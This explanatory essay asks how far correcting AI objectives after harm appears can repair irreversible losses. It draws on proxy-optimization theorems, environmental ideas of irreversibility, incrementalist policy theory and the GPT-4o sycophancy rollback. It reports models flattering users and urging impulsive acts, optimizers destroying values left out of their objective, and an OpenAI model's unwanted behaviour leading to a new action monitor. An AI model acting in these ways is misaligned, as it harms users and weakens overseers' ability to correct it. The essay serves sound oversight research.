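# Irreversible Losses and the Limits of Correcting AI Objectives as Problems Appear

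## How the correction loop works and what it takes for granted

Designers of AI systems usually specify an objective rather than spelling out behaviour step by step. The objective is a score that the system should raise, and an optimization algorithm searches for behaviour that raises it. The score nearly always omits some things people value. A company that ranks videos can count clicks and minutes watched, but it has no comparable measure of whether the videos leave viewers better informed or lonelier. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, such a score is called a *proxy objective*, and the valued things it omits are its *unmentioned attributes*. Systems that optimize the proxy hard tend to sacrifice these attributes.

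One remedy for a flawed AI objective is the *correction loop*, in which people run the system, notice harm, revise the objective and run the system again. Because the loop reacts to damage, it can restore only what is recoverable, and some losses are permanent. People disagree about whether this is a small gap in the remedy or a fatal one, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the loop is supposed to achieve and under what conditions.

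*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) connects the underlying difficulty to the economics of contracts, where Holmstrom and Milgrom used the example of a schoolteacher. Test scores are easy to measure, but creative problem-solving is not, so a bonus for high scores encourages the teacher to spend more time on test preparation. This does damage because both kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's limited time. A school may therefore do better to pay a fixed salary.

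### A model of an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a paper from the 2020 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, expresses this reasoning mathematically. In its model, a human wants to change the world but has to act through a "robot", the paper's word for any AI agent. The state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, each the level of one attribute that the human cares about. Her utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, defines which states are physically possible. C also rises with every attribute, so all of them draw on a common stock of resources. Each attribute has a minimum level.

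The human cannot write all L attributes into the robot's objective, so she picks J < L of them and supplies a proxy utility that depends only on those. The robot then moves the state continuously through possible states until the proxy utility approaches its highest attainable value. The human knows nothing else about the route the robot will take.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, a constraint that represents users' finite attention and the finite space on the screen. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The recommender starts from a chronological or random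 ranking, with diversity and well-being high.

Some illustrative starting values show what happens next, on the supposition that the ranking shifts its budget evenly.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

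The proxy rises throughout. True utility rises with it at first, reaches the highest value the budget allows, and then falls below its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their version of the example for every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen, and every pair ended in a loss.

Two theorems generalize the pattern. Theorem 1 shows that if the robot settles anywhere, it settles with every attribute missing from its objective at its minimum. If diversity were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed budget on revenue and score higher, so it would not yet have settled. A referee in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) recognized in this result an informal warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an optimizer will often push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values.

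An attribute's floor may be tolerable, but Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which reaching it is a disaster. For any level of utility, however low, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy indefinitely will end at or below that level if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This holds exactly when, for every level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads somewhere impossible or bad. The usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds if the benefit per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows, if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, and if increasing an attribute always takes more than a negligible amount of resources. The result does not depend on which algorithm the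 robot uses.

Another referee restated these results in plain prose as the claim that an agent that gains by moving in some direction will move as far as it can, and found this close to the premises. The referee complained that the requirement that everything rise with every attribute was "doing a lot of work". The complaint is fair, because the theorems establish what follows when goods compete for shared resources and returns diminish, but do not measure how often real systems fit that description. Systems that depend on teachers' hours or users' attention plausibly fit it.

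### Changing the objective on a schedule

Because a fixed proxy eventually fails, the interactive version of the model lets the human change it. She intervenes at regular intervals of length δ, each time looking at the whole path the state has taken so far. She then sends the robot a new proxy utility, leaves the old one in place, or sends the signal OFF, which freezes the world in its current state. Unless she sends OFF, the robot heads for the optimum of its current proxy until the next intervention.

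The off switch alone removes the guarantee of disaster, because the human can always stop the robot, but it does not yet produce any benefit. Proposition 3 covers the worst case. If the human knows only that the robot will raise the proxy, the gain she can count on is zero, and she gets it by sending OFF immediately. The proof uses a robot that raises one mentioned attribute at the rate ε and lowers an unmentioned one at the rate 1/ε. If ε is 0.001, each unit of time adds 0.001 units to the first attribute and removes 1,000 units from the second. Checking more often does not prevent the loss, because for any interval between checks there is an ε small enough to make the exchange harmful.

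Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsatisfying and rule it out by assuming that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it disturbs the world no more than its proxy score requires. More exactly, the robot enters a state only if no other possible state scores at least as well on the proxy while keeping every attribute at least as close to its starting level and at least one attribute closer. Such a robot can still reduce diversity, but only to increase revenue or engagement, so it moves resources and never destroys them. Much of what follows depends on this assumption, which excludes accidents and waste, a good part of the harm we would expect from a careless agent.

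With an efficient robot, the human can choose a proxy that helps, but she needs to know where a unit of resources does the most good. An attribute's *sensitivity* measures this. It is the attribute's marginal utility divided by its marginal resource cost, or (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ). In the recommender, it equals one divided by twice the attribute's current level. At the start in the table, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.25, and diversity and well-being about 0.07, so the designers' proxy was the right choice at first. When all four levels reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, at 0.1. After that, the ordering reverses and the same proxy does harm. Hadfield-Menell suggests this may be part of why optimization so often works well in the short term.

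Theorem 3 gives the local guarantee. If the human puts the J most sensitive attributes into the proxy, values them as she truly does, and enters the others at their present levels, then any efficient move within some neighbourhood of the current state that raises the proxy also raises her real utility. Each unit of resources moved from a less sensitive attribute to a more sensitive one yields a gain equal to the difference in their sensitivities, so the total gain grows in proportion to the distance travelled. The error, which comes from sensitivities shifting as the levels change, grows with the square of the distance, so over short distances the gain is larger.

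Proposition 4 combines these short distances into a loop in which the human lets the robot run inside the neighbourhood, picks a new proxy before it can leave, and repeats. If the robot changes the world at a rate below ε and the human intervenes every δ units of time, the robot travels less than εδ between interventions. That distance must fit inside the neighbourhood, so the human must check twice as often if the robot works twice as fast.

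The guarantee no longer holds when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are tied, because no set of J attributes is then strictly more sensitive than the rest. This can happen before the system reaches the best state. For example, a recommender with three attributes at 4 and the fourth at about 7.2 uses its full budget and has a utility of 19.2 out of a possible 20. But if its proxy can include only two attributes, the three at 4 tie for most sensitive, so no pair ranks strictly highest.

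Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell close the remaining gap by combining the updates with impact minimization, which in their model means that the robot holds every unmentioned attribute exactly constant. The human now names the most and least sensitive attributes, so the robot can trade only between those two. In the example, it first evens out a 4 and the 7.2, leaving both at about 5.8. A second trade between a 5.8 and a 4 brings both to 5, and a third does the same for the remaining pair, bringing utility to 20. By Proposition 5, the procedure always converges to a state that is best for the human, given diminishing returns in utility and a convex constraint.

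Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that holding everything else constant is a demanding requirement, and one of the NeurIPS referees doubted that it is desirable. The rule makes sense only if nothing changes unless the robot changes it. If a tree grows in the robot's environment and its height is an unmentioned attribute, for example, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

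The model assumes that the human sees every attribute and knows what it is worth. To find the J most sensitive attributes, she has to compare all L of them, which requires knowing both U and C. The referee who brought up the tree objected that a designer who knew U could simply give it to the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's restriction on what the human can write into an objective partly answers this, since someone may well recognize her most pressing concern of the moment without being able to write down all her values. But the referee also observed that people are often unaware of some of the attributes that matter most to them, and the model does not account for this. An attribute that nobody thinks to look at never enters the comparison. The model also does not cover mistaken judgement or disagreement among several people, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave to future work.

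The robot must be slow relative to its supervisor. The size of the safe neighbourhood depends on how quickly sensitivities shift and on the gap between the attributes in the proxy and those outside it, so the human has to know something about the curvature of her preferences to decide how often to check. In the recommender, the gap narrows as the levels approach one another, so the safe step gets shorter as things improve. A checking interval that was safe in the first week can be too long by the tenth.

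The human must also still be able to intervene. In the model, OFF always works and the robot always adopts the new proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe preserving this ability as key to their solution, and Hadfield-Menell concedes in his dissertation that the protocol "presumed the ability to stop the system" and to change its incentives at will. A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest edited by Rohin Shah, added that frequent updates would probably help preserve that ability, which is a second reason the checking interval matters.

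The model also implicitly assumes that every transition can be reversed. The robot can move between any two possible states by lowering each attribute to the smaller of its two values, then raising those that need raising. Lowering never breaks the constraint, and the raising stops at a state already assumed to be possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this same path in proving Theorem 2. C is also a fixed function of the current levels, so a unit of diversity takes the same resources whether the platform has always had it or wiped it out last year, and a community that has broken up can always be restored. Hadfield-Menell notes that the model leaves out the dynamics of the world.

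### Preventing harm and repairing it

The local guarantee does not depend on reversibility. Under Proposition 4, every interval ends with higher utility than it began, so there is never a net loss to undo. The human replaces the proxy on schedule, before the state leaves the neighbourhood, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The same contributor to the Alignment Newsletter found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even when every movement can be reversed. It matters because timely updates prevent total utility from falling. Single attributes do fall along the way, however, and the human has to weigh each fall correctly at the time, including whether it is permanent. Proposition 5 depends more on reversibility, since a trade between two attributes can push one of them below its final level, and a later trade then has to raise it again.

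Suppose the human doesn't notice the problem until the recommender has reached the end of the table, where diversity and well-being are at zero and utility is 14.1. She then adds diversity and well-being to the proxy, and the robot shifts the budget back. When the levels return to 5, she stops it, with utility at 20. The period of lower utility has no lasting effect in the model because U depends only on the present state. Theorem 3 and Proposition 4 don't guarantee this recovery, which was possible because the changes could be reversed.

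In practice, correction loops mostly resemble this late arrival. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

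Automated evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because of the users' reactions. The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

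The correction loop worked quickly here, taking roughly five days from the start of the release to the end of the rollback. OpenAI had kept its ability to intervene, but it lacked the human's view of the whole state. None of its release tests measured the attribute that suffered, so the signal to act was harm that users were already experiencing. No theorem about small safe steps applies to that situation, and the outcome depended on what could be undone.

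OpenAI could restore the earlier version of the model because it still had it. The rollback would not have restored a job that a user had quit, or a relationship with a relative that a user had broken off, on the assistant's encouragement. OpenAI gives no estimate of whether or how often such things happened. Hadfield-Menell advises companies to shorten the delay between identifying an unexpected consequence and adjusting the system. If OpenAI had acted on the Friday, fewer people would have had such conversations, but this would not have helped users who had already followed the assistant's encouragement.

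## What makes a loss irreversible rather than costly or slow to reverse

Suppose three users quit their jobs on ChatGPT's encouragement before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update. One gets her job back within a week, another finds similar work after a year, and the third, who worked in a dying trade, never gets back into it. The advice harmed all three, but only the third lost a livelihood permanently. How much damage the correction loop leaves unrepaired depends on how many losses are like the third, though people often call all three irreversible.

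### Four kinds of loss

A death is the clearest case of a *strictly* irreversible loss, one that no means could undo. The person was unique, and the memories and character that made up that person were lost with the brain that held them. Later technology cannot restore them because the information no longer exists.

The loss of helium from an exhausted gas field is *practically* irreversible. The atoms still exist, but once users release them, they mix into the air, where helium makes up about five parts per million, and some eventually escape into space. Recovering useful amounts is too expensive, though a cheaper process might one day change that.

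River pollution is costly to reverse, but a city willing to pay can stop the discharge, dredge the riverbed and restock the fish. Clearing an old-growth forest for timber is slow to reverse. Seedlings are cheap, but they may need three hundred years to reach the age of the trees that were cut down.

An irreversible loss can be hard to distinguish from one that is costly or slow to reverse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, and that the useful question is how much it would cost to reverse a loss. Recovery also tends to get more expensive as it nears completion. Eckerström Liedholm, in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, gives the example of flour spilled on a floor. Most of it comes up easily, but the last particle is almost impossible to find. Nearly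 every spill would be irreversible if only complete recovery counted, so the chance of complete recovery is a poor test of reversibility.

### Who restores what, by when and at what cost

Calling a loss irreversible means little without specifying who would have to restore exactly what, by what date, and with what budget. Writers often omit these details. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 scientific articles that used one of the two concepts substantively and found that about three-quarters gave no definition.

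Whether a loss can be reversed depends partly on who would have to reverse it. A village cannot clean up a river that a national government could clean up easily. An actor may also be able to reverse a loss but not do so. Sunstein describes a 1989 case about a US statute that requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. The judge, Stephen Breyer, worried about agencies that build first and study later. An agency could physically demolish a nearly finished project after an unfavourable study, but Breyer pointed to a "psychological instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". If the agency could reverse a loss but won't, the loss is practically irreversible for everyone else. Buhr and colleagues likewise observe that effects may be called "irreversible" because the people in charge have decided they are too costly to reverse.

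Whether a loss counts as irreversible can depend on the choice of time horizon alone. Buhr and colleagues reproduce two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In its fifth assessment report, the IPCC compared the time a system needs to recover with the time the damage took. In its sixth, it compared recovery time with whatever time scale is of interest. If a lake degrades over ten years and needs a hundred to recover, the change looks irreversible under the fifth report's definition, because recovery takes ten times as long as the damage. Under the sixth report's definition, the change is irreversible for someone planning the next twenty years but reversible for someone considering the next thousand.

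Both definitions also refer only to recovery through natural processes. A correction loop relies on deliberate human effort, so it may still be able to repair damage that the IPCC classifies as "irreversible".

The same review discusses two influential studies of climate tipping points, which distinguish a political time horizon of less than a century from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The cleared forest is a permanent loss on the political horizon but a temporary one on the ethical horizon. Longer horizons can hide permanent losses, however. Ice sheets may return over geological time, but species that die out in the meantime will not.

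A missed deadline doesn't prove that a loss is permanent. Kim and colleagues (2022), whose definition is among those Buhr and colleagues collected, studied whether the climate would return to its starting state if people removed carbon dioxide from the air. They point out that a climate that hasn't recovered by the time carbon dioxide is back at its old level may still recover later. Seeing a recovery proves that it was possible, but years without one show only that any recovery takes longer than that. Strong evidence of permanence has to come from the mechanism, such as knowing that nobody kept a copy of the lost information. If someone revises a recommender's objective and sees no revival in a damaged community after a year, they can't tell from the wait alone whether the community is recovering slowly or has gone. This uncertainty doesn't justify asking for more time indefinitely, since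 a recovery that comes after the members have died doesn't help them.

Whether a loss is irreversible depends most on how we describe what has to come back. A cleared forest may return as tree cover within decades and as old growth within centuries, but never as the same forest, with the same trees and an unbroken history. Buhr and colleagues list heavy water pollution alongside extinction as a change that nobody can reverse at all. This seems too strong if the aim is water fit for fish and swimmers, but it may be right if the aim is to restore the exact community of plants and animals that lived there before.

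The same choice arises for whole societies. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish a severe but recoverable disaster from irreversible collapse by whether people keep, or can rebuild, the capacity for a viable human future. On their account, civilization can recover without reproducing today's institutions or technologies. Someone who cares about a particular language or constitution could agree that a disaster was recoverable in this sense and still have lost that language or constitution forever.

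### Restoration and compensation

When restoration fails, people may still be able to compensate for a loss with something else, which makes the loss less bad but does not reverse it. Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, discusses an argument by the political philosopher Brian Barry about non-renewable resources. Barry argued that those who deplete such a resource should leave behind enough technology and capital to keep later people's productive capacity as high as it would have been. He rejected the view that justice requires leaving the resource untouched, because then no generation could ever use it. Applied to helium, Barry's proposal would mean leaving machines that do the same jobs without it, so that later people would have much less to complain about even though the helium was gone.

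Doorn objects that productive capacity is too narrow a standard because it overlooks homes and ecosystems. She also warns against judging compensation by whether later people are content. Her example is a proposal to build two enormous dams that would turn the North Sea into a freshwater lake. If the dams ended the main bird migrations over north-western Europe, people born afterwards might never know the pleasure of the birds and so not miss them, but that wouldn't make the loss acceptable.

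Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversible harm also differ in whether compensation can ever be enough. One comes from economics, where an irreversible investment is a sunk cost. A firm cannot get back what it spent on advertising, but it can resell a bond. Office equipment lies in between, because it resells for much less than the firm paid. A firm that spends early gives up the freedom to decide later with better information, but a good enough return can compensate for that loss.

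The other conception comes from environmental ethics. Sunstein argues that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they usually mean that the species was unique and that they did not value it the way they value money, not just that the loss is large and permanent. A river restored through an artificial channel may carry the same water, but people who valued the original river's origins and history would not find it an adequate substitute. Sunstein adds that unique goods are not infinitely valuable, since people will pay only so much to protect a species and go only so far out of their way to see a friend.

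US courts generally refuse to halt a project before trial unless the plaintiff is likely to suffer "irreparable harm". In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected some lower courts' presumption that environmental damage always qualifies, but observed that such damage is often permanent or at least long-lasting, and that money can seldom remedy it adequately. The Court thus put permanent and long-lasting losses in the same class. Sunstein's later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), extends the idea to losses for which the available remedy is not enough, or for which outsiders can never know whether it is enough.

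Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example cannot represent this distinction. Its utility is a plain sum, so one more unit of revenue exactly makes up for one lost unit of community well-being. Someone who saw only the total could not tell whether a platform had rebuilt its communities or replaced them with something else, a difference many members of those communities would presumably care about.

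### Whether every loss is irreversible

A sceptic may object that calling a loss irreversible doesn't distinguish it from any other loss, because time runs in one direction and every event is irreversible. Sunstein grants that this is true in one sense. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back, and a divorce doesn't change the fact that two people were married. Physics appears to support the objection too. Buhr and colleagues note that thermodynamic irreversibility is normal for matter at everyday scales, and that no real process is completely reversible.

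Philosophers have distinguished several senses of "irreversible." Humphrey (2001), in *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics*, uses three conceptions, and Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. Manson asks what each sense applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. He then examines how writers on the precautionary principle use the word. That principle appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement that calls for cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage" even when the science is uncertain. The declaration must mean something narrower than the thermodynamic sense, in which even boiling a kettle is irreversible.

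People who worry about irreversible loss are better described as worrying about the loss of valued options that have no adequate substitute. The tennis player can work tomorrow, and the couple can go somewhere else next July and will probably not feel that much is missing. A permanent loss also doesn't matter if the thing lost had no value, as Sunstein illustrates with a wisdom tooth. In *Irreversible Losses* (2019), Spiekermann asks why people worry more about the Great Barrier Reef than about a local pond that somebody fills in, when the pond may be just as impossible to bring back. He concludes that an account of irreversible loss needs a theory of what will be valuable to future generations. Nobody knows how those generations will choose to live, and a permanent loss may remove the options they would have valued most. In a later chapter, *Irreversible loss* (2022), Spiekermann rejects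 the charge that the notion is empty and adds that people have reason to care whether some goods outlast them.

This reply works, but it makes irreversibility partly a matter of judgement. Two people who agree on every physical fact about a drained wetland may disagree about whether anything adequately replaces it, and so about whether its loss is irreversible in the sense that matters. Buhr and colleagues accept this and describe environmental irreversibility as a "thick" concept, the philosophers' term for one that both describes and evaluates.

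The sceptic is also right that lost time cannot be recovered. Someone who fully recovers from a year of illness has still lost that year. Similarly, if a correction loop restores everything that an AI system damaged, the people affected do not get back the time they spent living with the damage.

### Depth, duration and the cost of return

A rough measure of a loss should therefore count more than whether it is permanent. One way is to multiply the loss's depth by its duration, then add the cost of reversing it. Depth means how much worse off people are in an average year, after allowing for any substitutes. The invented figures below apply this measure over a hundred years, with every quantity in the same units of value.

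| Loss | Depth per year | Years of loss | Cost of return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pond, filled in for good | 1 | 100 | none attempted | 100 |
| A river, cleaned up | 10 | 40 | 50 | 450 |
| The same river, left alone | 10 | 100 | none attempted | 1,000 |
| A reef, lost for good | 20 | 100 | none possible | 2,000 |

The river recovers completely after a clean-up but still costs four and a half times as much as the pond, which never recovers. The two river rows also show that a budget can determine whether a loss is reversible in practice. A town with 50 units should spend them on the clean-up, because doing so avoids a further 550 in losses. For a town that can raise only 30, the damage to the river is practically irreversible and the loss is 1,000.

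The ranking depends heavily on the time horizon. The pond's total loss grows by one unit a year, so after 450 years it overtakes that of the cleaned-up river. With no horizon and no discounting, any permanent loss adds up to infinity, and the pond ranks level with the reef. Anyone who uses the measure therefore has to choose and defend a cut-off or a discount rate. The measure also puts a pond and a reef on a single scale, which anyone persuaded by Sunstein's argument about unique goods will accept only as a convenience. It also leaves out the value of keeping choices open.

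Even so, it shows the harm people suffer before a recovery is complete and the cost of the recovery itself, both of which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model omits. In the table, forty years of dirty water count for 400 units even though the river ends up clean. If the town notices the pollution early enough to shorten the recovery to twenty years, the total falls from 450 to 250. If nobody can restore the filled-in pond, noticing its loss sooner doesn't reduce the total.

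## The case for correcting problems as they appear

Defenders of the correction loop expect most harms to resemble the polluted river, which harms a town less the sooner the town notices the problem. They also doubt that anyone could do better by trying to foresee every harm before acting. The effects of a new law or technology depend on how millions of people respond to it, and planners learn that only when people respond. So it is better to take a small step, look at what happened and adjust. This argument is much older than AI, and its fullest versions come from philosophers and political scientists.

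### Small steps in politics

The philosopher Karl Popper defended "piecemeal social engineering" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). A piecemeal reformer changes one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance, and compares the results with what she expected, while a utopian reformer rebuilds the whole society from a blueprint. Popper thought that science advances when people test their guesses in ways that could refute them, and he regarded a reform as a guess of this kind. A government that changes one thing and sees hardship increase has some chance of finding the cause, but nobody can tell which change did the damage if it changes everything at once. A government committed to a grand plan also has to ignore many complaints, including those that point to serious faults in the plan.

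Popper added that when a piecemeal reform fails, the damage is limited and readjustment is not very difficult. His argument is weaker when failures are hard to reverse.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials already work in small steps and are right to do so. The textbook method was to rank all their values, list every possible policy and predict what each would do, but no official has the time or knowledge for this. Instead, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy. Past experience is a fair guide to such options, and mistakes show up soon enough for officials to correct them in the next step.

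Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* highlights another part of Lindblom's account, the continual adjustment among groups that a policy is likely to affect. This adjustment can help reveal unmentioned attributes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, one human has to notice everything of value herself, whereas in Lindblom's politics a group that cares about something the officials overlooked will complain. Lindblom did not claim that every interest has a strong enough watchdog, and people not yet born have none.

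Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, applied similar reasoning to technological danger in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted *anticipation*, predicting and preventing dangers, with *resilience*, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and to recover from them. A town that spends its whole health budget on a vaccine against one disease gains nothing if a different disease arrives, but trained nurses would help with either. Wildavsky therefore favoured resources that people can redirect, such as wealth, knowledge and good communications. He still recommended anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, but he thought such cases were uncommon.

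### Collingridge on decisions under ignorance

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, worked out what this approach requires of a technology. People can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can change the technology. Collingridge's "dilemma of control" is that both conditions are seldom met at once. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Once those harms were plain, control had become "costly and slow" because of what Collingridge called entrenchment, meaning that other technologies had developed around the car and changing it meant changing them too.

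Most attempts to escape the dilemma aim at better prediction. Collingridge thought they would fail, because standard decision theory weighs each outcome by its probability, and the developers of a new technology cannot even list the outcomes. He called this deciding under ignorance. Since mistakes are inevitable and will come to light late, he wanted people to choose technologies they will still be able to change at that point. The table applies his criteria to a utility choosing power stations.

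| Criterion | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | People can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and its costs are small and easy to eliminate | Spare capacity shows up within a year, and the utility can sell it |
| Controllability | People can steer the system quickly and at low cost | The utility can add or close a station within months |
| Flexibility | Many options stay open | The utility can still turn to wind, gas or insulation |
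| Insensitivity to error | The wrong choice pays almost as well as the right one | Bills barely rise if the demand forecast is wrong |

Collingridge expected technologies to become harder to change by default, so anyone who plans to correct them later has to build in that ability and pay for it. Genus and Stirling report his view that people should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally. They also list the warning signs he found in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure.

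He also saw that feedback can mislead. In what he called the hedging circle, energy planners forecast high growth in demand and build enough supply to meet it. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, which makes the forecast look correct. Planners who watch only demand never discover that they could have built less.

Suppose, for example, that the utility will need either four or ten units of capacity. One large station would supply all ten for 100, while small stations, built as demand grows, cost 12 per unit. If demand reaches ten units, the small stations cost 120, which is 20 more than the large one. If demand stops at four, they cost 48, which is 52 less. The flexible option is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of low demand is above about 28 per cent.

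Croy's main objection is that this calculation needs knowledge that Collingridge has ruled out. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out the cost of monitoring it. The mistakes that flexibility guards against might also be trivial. Collingridge held that people can judge flexibility from the system alone, without knowing how the world will treat it. This is true in the example, since anyone can see that it is easier to stop halfway when building small stations. But the utility can't decide from that whether to pay the extra 20. Croy concludes that the case for corrigibility needs at least some predictive accuracy, and that developers should always keep some corrigible options among those they pursue. His objection doesn't refute Collingridge's criteria, but it means that nobody can apply them without a rough idea of how bad the mistakes could be.

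Late correction has a better record than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control usually lags behind harm but often catches up. Rich countries had millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, which they could do because even new machines emit familiar pollutants. According to the article, civil aviation and nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the hardest case, also have good safety records, but largely because engineers built in layers of protection that keep a failure from spreading. Those records support preparing for error in advance more than waiting for feedback. The article adds that late control counts as success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", without sudden collapses or irreversible changes in the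 meantime.

### Iterative deployment and resilience to AI

AI companies call their version of this approach *iterative deployment*. They release a series of gradually more capable systems and use what they learn from each to make the next one safer. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, to arrive in a sudden jump. It says it therefore treated weak systems with exaggerated caution, as practice, and initially held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that Miles Brundage, who once led policy work at OpenAI, disputes this account of GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of systems, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".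 Real use exposes problems that theory and laboratory tests miss, and gives society time to adapt.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company applying this policy. In limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that examines a whole run of actions instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. After several weeks of renewed use, it had seen no serious circumvention. These results are OpenAI's assessment of its own work over a short period, but the approach is close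 to what Collingridge asked for, because OpenAI kept the first use small and kept the power to stop it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves quickly. That would leave time to correct problems. They also argue that a company would trust an AI system with critical decisions only after it had proved reliable in less important work, so many failures should appear while the stakes are low.

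Like Wildavsky, they recommend resilience, by which they mean acting before a harm occurs to limit the damage it does. Their proposals include reporting of AI incidents, technical expertise in government and stronger defences against cyberattacks. They are wary of trying to restrict powerful AI to a few groups, because a society that relies on this restriction has little other protection if one more group obtains the technology.

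Their point about slow adoption applies better to new uses of AI than to changes in a product people already use. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025, and the company released its sycophantic update over two days.

### What the GPT-4o rollback restored

OpenAI's return to the previous version of the model went well technically. Free users had it back by Tuesday 29 April, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) noted that paying users were due to get it later that day. Few technologies have a lower control cost, Collingridge's term for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Because OpenAI ran the service itself, it did not have to recall anything from customers.

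But the model OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI went back to a version from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates, which included that version, as too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

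Altman had received warnings in March, in emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI did not release GPT-5, a less validating default model, until August. The company took five days to remove the fault that users were mocking in public, but about five months to deal with the wider problem.

The difference was largely in detection. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It did track how often users returned, and they returned more often in trials of the April update, so by that measure the mistake looked like a success, as in Collingridge's hedging circle.

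Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The investigation covers a longer period than the few days of the April update and does not show that the update caused these cases. Fortune (2025) reported stronger claims in seven lawsuits filed on one day that November, four of them over suicides. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes similar allegations about another death. If the allegations are true, OpenAI may owe the families compensation, but no later version of the model can restore what they lost. People who recovered from a crisis did regain something, but not because of a rollback.

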